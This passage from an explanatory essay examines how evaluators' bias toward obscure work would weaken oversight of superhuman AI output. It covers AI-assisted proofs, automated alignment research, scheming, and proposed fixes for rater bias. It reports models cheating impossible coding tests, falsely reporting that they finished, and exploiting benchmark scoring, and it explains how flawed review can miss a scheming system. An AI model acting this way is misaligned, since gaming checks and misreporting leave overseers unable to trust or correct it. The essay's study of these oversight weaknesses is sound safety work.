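These checks overlap, so a single faulty program could not have produced the verdict. These mathematicians used programs that were unlikely to make the same mistakes, whereas Brooks had asked the same chatbot repeatedly.

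The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is correct, but understanding it is taking longer. On the day it was released, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A human-readable proof about an idealised fluid came first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which was readable in principle but needed more work, came second. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

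Written versions did not solve the problem. Torres reports that Alpöge had produced some that ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages an hour, much faster than anyone can check a proof, a mathematician would need more than six working years to read one.

Within two days, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove, and it marks what it takes from the Lean code. A much shorter version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that drew on all this work but left one necessary bound unproved. Simple proofs of the Exponential Time result had appeared within two days, so the time people need to understand an AI result varies a great deal, even when a computer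 has already confirmed it.

### Rejecting work because it is opaque

Evaluators who distrust everything they cannot follow would have rejected the Riemann proof. They might well have preferred another proof of the same hypothesis that appeared that day, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and for people to read. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft a year earlier than planned, after another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had spent months reading it. But about eight hours after posting it, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in Masullo's proof.

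Rejecting correct work also does harm. A computer scientist who dismissed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis because OpenAI's paper was badly written would go on relying on a false assumption. In both cases, evaluators could avoid rejecting a correct proof without being impressed by its obscurity, because they could check the proof without following it.

A computer can check a claim only if someone can state it in a formal language, which rules out most work outside mathematics and programming. Such a check would have helped only partly with Hsu's paper. It could have confirmed the algebra, but a physicist would still have had to judge whether the criterion fitted the question.

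## How the bias would act on the oversight of superhuman work

When a computer can't check the work, developers often rely on an evaluator's scores. They have a model write several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, or they train the model to write more outputs like it. A small obscurity effect does little harm as long as the evaluator can also recognise good work, but far more once they can't.

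### Picking the best of 16 outputs

Suppose an evaluator gives each output the score

$$S = aQ + bO$$

where $Q$ is the output's quality and $O$ is its obscurity. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other. The weight $a$ is the evaluator's ability to check the work, and $b$ is the size of the obscurity effect.

The scores then follow a bell curve too, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. On average, the best of 16 scores lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and obscurity contribute to that lead in proportion to their weights:

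$$E[Q] = \frac{1.77\,a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad E[O] = \frac{1.77\,b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

| Ability to check ($a$) | Obscurity effect ($b$) | Expected quality of the chosen output | Expected obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −1.73 |

The bias is the same in the second, third and fourth rows, and only the evaluator's ability to check the work falls. An evaluator could have this bias for years while judging work in their own field and lose about a tenth of the quality they could have had. The same evaluator would lose four fifths of it when judging work they can barely check.

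Choosing from more outputs mainly increases obscurity. With 1,000 outputs instead of 16, the 1.77 becomes 3.24, so in the fourth row quality would rise from 0.35 to 0.64 and obscurity from 1.73 to 3.18.

The evaluator in the last row marks obscure work down and so picks very clear outputs. Their quality is no higher than in the row above, because the evaluator passes over good work that is hard to follow in favor of mediocre work that is clear. Telling evaluators to distrust whatever they can't follow therefore replaces a bias toward obscure work with a bias against it.

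As with Arena's votes, adding more evaluators doesn't help if they share the bias. A single unbiased evaluator with $a = 0.1$ and a random error of 0.5 in their scores chooses as badly as the biased evaluator, with an expected quality of 0.35. Averaging the scores of 100 such unbiased evaluators reduces the random error to 0.05 and raises expected quality to 1.58, whereas averaging the scores of 100 evaluators who all have the same obscurity effect leaves expected quality at 0.35.

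The weights are invented, and the model's assumptions could fail. The most doubtful assumption is that quality and obscurity are unrelated. If their correlation is −0.3, the evaluator in the fourth row picks outputs of quality −0.18, which is worse than picking at random. If it is +0.3, quality rises to 0.82, because obscurity is then a weak sign of merit. The journal records suggest a negative correlation for AI-assisted manuscripts, but an AI model that tackles harder problems than its rivals might produce a positive one.

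The bias may also vary. Readers who notice why a text is difficult may discount the difficulty, and those who are completely lost may be more or less impressed than those who are slightly lost. Picking from 16 outputs only selects among texts the model already writes, but training can make its writing more obscure.

### Safety research that nobody can grade

Mistaken approval would be especially harmful in AI safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help determine whether the next is safe. This would produce an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden objective.

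The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Some of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the system a developer wants to release.

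They expect AI research to be harder to review than human research mainly because training on approval concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes exactly the kinds of error they found, the next batch contains 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, of which the reviewers find 9 and miss 17. Training has made the papers better, but the number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 88% and the number they miss by only 35%, so the papers look much more reliable than they are.

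This does not require an obscurity effect, only that reviewers are worse at catching some errors than others. Obscurity matters more for another of the paper's claims, that safety arguments for very capable systems may rest on concepts or rules of thumb that people cannot follow at all. A reviewer would then have to reject the argument or approve it on some other basis, such as the agent's record. A reviewer who takes their own confusion as a sign of depth would tend to approve the argument, along with any errors it contains.

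Some errors could escape review because no person would make them. In the paper's example, an agent names a file *scheming_test.py*, which alerts the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might understand every line of the code without thinking to check the file's name.

Errors can also arise when people combine sound papers. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result that a safe system would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the system is scheming, and treats the papers as independent, will lower that estimate to 0.1%. But if all ten papers rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming system would pass every test if it were false, the chance of scheming is about 9%. The same problem arises when reviewers share a bias.

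In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The paper argues its case without measuring how often undetected errors occur. It does cite errors that recent models made on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these errors, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

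### Grading research by its results

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had made a more optimistic case a few months earlier in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike argues that people only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, so they don't have to oversee a superhuman system directly. They could read and understand this AI's work, because it would be at their own level and in their own field. In terms of the selection model, the handover would happen while $a$ was still high.

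Leike concedes that the approach has a gap. Anthropic's researchers worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, replied that fuzzy judgments occur throughout the research process, even in an agent's choice of what to plot, so reviewers can't check them separately. Closely related models would also tend to misjudge the same things.

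In the comments on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, one reader argues that people will trust AI research less. They already ask for stronger evidence that AI-written code works than they would for a colleague's. The reader expects the main result to be lost productivity, with millions of AI papers shifting opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. This is a good reply to the claim that people will become overconfident. However, discounting every output equally doesn't change which one gets the highest score, so a developer would still select, and train for, the same outputs.

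Another approach is to remove people's impressions from the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), citing the argument by Bowkis and colleagues and choosing problems to which it doesn't apply. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small open models. Three to five benchmarks for each fault measured whether a method worked, and a further benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was general.

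For all ten faults, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also did better than 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. That comparison favors the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score.

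An obscure method has no advantage when a benchmark scores the work, but an agent can still exploit the benchmark. In an earlier test, Anthropic had a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that resembles human oversight of superhuman AI. A score of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week and Claude agents then reached 0.97. The agents also exploited the scoring in ways that Anthropic had not anticipated, and the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck is moving towards the design of evaluations. People still have to judge whether an evaluation measures the right thing, which is also a fuzzy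 task.

Rewarding results can also make the work harder to follow, as happened with the school maths solutions and the tangled programs. Chen and colleagues guard against this by requiring each agent to write a short paper about its method before it sees any results. A separate AI monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.

Many safety questions have no measurable result. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, but less so about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Other questions have a measurable result, but nobody can responsibly release a system that might be dangerous in order to observe it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls this problem "unsafe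 to verify".

### Working out what the evaluator believed

If developers have to use human ratings, they could try to correct them. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only looked as though it was holding the ball because it was in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that this feedback is still useful if a developer knows what the evaluators believed. It shows that they value grasping, so the developer can then reward real grasping.

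In their theory, an output has several features, and the evaluator places a value $r_i$ on each. Let $\lambda_i$ be how much of feature $i$ the output really has and $\epsilon_i$ how much the evaluator believes it has. Then

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_i \epsilon_i r_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$$

A simplified version of their coding example, with invented scores, shows how the correction works. An evaluator gives −3 to a program they can see is valid but insecure, and +2 to another that seems valid and secure but has a security hole they missed. Both programs are valid and insecure, so the scores look contradictory to someone who knows only what the programs contain. But someone who also knows what the evaluator believed can work out that validity is worth 2 and a security hole −5, so the second program should have scored −3 as well.

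The method requires evaluators to catch some instances of a fault, though not all of them. It fails if an evaluator never notices a security hole in any program, because the feedback then contains no information about how they value security. A system could even infer that they like holes.

To apply this idea to an obscurity effect, a developer would estimate $bO$ and subtract it from the score, leaving only the part that depends on quality. This requires knowing what evaluators believe, which is hard to find out. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a very capable AI model to represent what an output is really like. To represent the evaluator's view, they would use activations from the same model when it is told to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier version in its training that might have the same blind spots as people. The developer would train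 a simple probe to predict human feedback from the activations representing the evaluator's view, then apply it to the activations representing the actual output.

Unlike an ordinary probe, this one is meant to avoid repeating the labellers' mistakes. But Lang and Forré acknowledge that the proposal is speculative, and they report no experiments. An instruction to think like a person may change what a model writes without changing its activations in the right way, and an early version of a model may miss different things than people do. For the proposal to work, the capable model must also represent whether a difficult argument is correct, which the evaluators can't check.

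### Letting people judge where the AI is unsure

Researchers have tested the more modest idea of dividing the judging between people and an AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them.

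The AI was more accurate than the human majority vote overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it scored 60.5% and the majority vote scored 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people help from the AI on the difficult sentences. Search results and short quotations from web pages worked best. They raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when the human raters had quotations to help them. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was up to 86% where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Raters who saw AI arguments for both answers did about as well as those with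 no help.

People could read a quotation and decide for themselves, whereas the AI's reasoning came with a conclusion they could adopt. This is evidence of overreliance, not of an obscurity effect, because the study did not vary how hard the reasoning was to follow. After the pool of raters had gained experience, quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided.

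Dividing the work this way helps only if people judge some cases better than the AI does, and the AI's confidence is a good guide to which cases those are. Both were true of factual sentences. In an advanced proof, the steps the AI is least sure about may be the ones people are least able to check.

Better tools can at least improve the ratings that people give. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared reward models trained on preferences labelled in different ways. Giving the labellers guidelines and a description of each task improved the reward model by 1.1 points. Letting them also use search engines and leading language models improved it by 3.2. In the selection model, such tools would raise $a$, which reduces the harm from an obscurity effect without anyone having to measure the effect.

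### Changing what raters do

The simplest safeguard is to test whether raters have understood an output before they rate it. Searches found no experiment on whether this weakens an obscurity effect. Asking raters whether they understood is unlikely to be enough, since participants in van der Miesen and colleagues' study reported a fair understanding of meaningless statements. It would be better to ask a question they can answer only from the text, such as which step of a proof uses a particular assumption. But a person or model must understand the output well enough to write that question.

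Developers would then have to decide what to do with outputs that few raters understood. If they treat a missing rating as a low one, they will reject good but difficult work, as the evaluator in the last row of the table does. If they ignore those outputs, the ratings will cover only the work that needed the least oversight. Sending them to a more qualified reviewer, or to a formal check where one exists, avoids both problems but costs more.

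Raters who don't understand an output could also say so, if the form allowed it. Datasets of human preferences rarely include an option to prefer neither answer, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because it seems to carry no information about the answers. Forced choices may also carry little information. When ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The form included "about the same", but judging two answers equally good is different from being unable to tell which is better.

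Jain and colleagues did offer "Can't confidently assess", but they asked raters to avoid it and counted it as a mistake. Raters need a reason to use such an option. If a correct verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "can't tell" earns nothing, raters score best by giving a verdict only when they are at least 75% sure. When Parrish and colleagues raised such a threshold from 60% to 75% in their two-turn debate experiment, judges who saw no arguments declined more often, but the accuracy of the answers they did give rose only from 81% to 83%, which suggests they were not very good at recognizing when they didn't know the answer.

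Planted outputs would test raters without relying on their self-reports. Developers already use attention checks, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed checks, incomplete answers or other odd behaviour. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes monitoring raters with questions whose answers are nearly certain, and estimates that certainty with a reward model. These methods can catch careless raters, but a conscientious person may pass every check and still be impressed by nonsense. Questions with near-certain answers are also probably the least likely to baffle raters.

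To detect an obscurity effect, a developer could plant pairs in which one answer makes sense and the other is a deliberately meaningless version of it. About 600 comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 54% preference for the nonsense from an even split. Searches found no such test for ratings of AI output, although Eriksson's equation and Heilig's sentences work on the same principle.

If every pair included nonsense, raters could do well by rejecting everything difficult, so the developer would also have to plant difficult work that is correct, such as machine-checked proofs. To test for bias for or against obscurity, the developer could have raters choose between a clear and an obscure version of the same proof. Having them choose between a correct proof and a copy with one broken step would test their ability to check. The developer would have to replace the planted items regularly,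 because raters may learn to spot them, as GPT seems to have done with Heilig's phrases.
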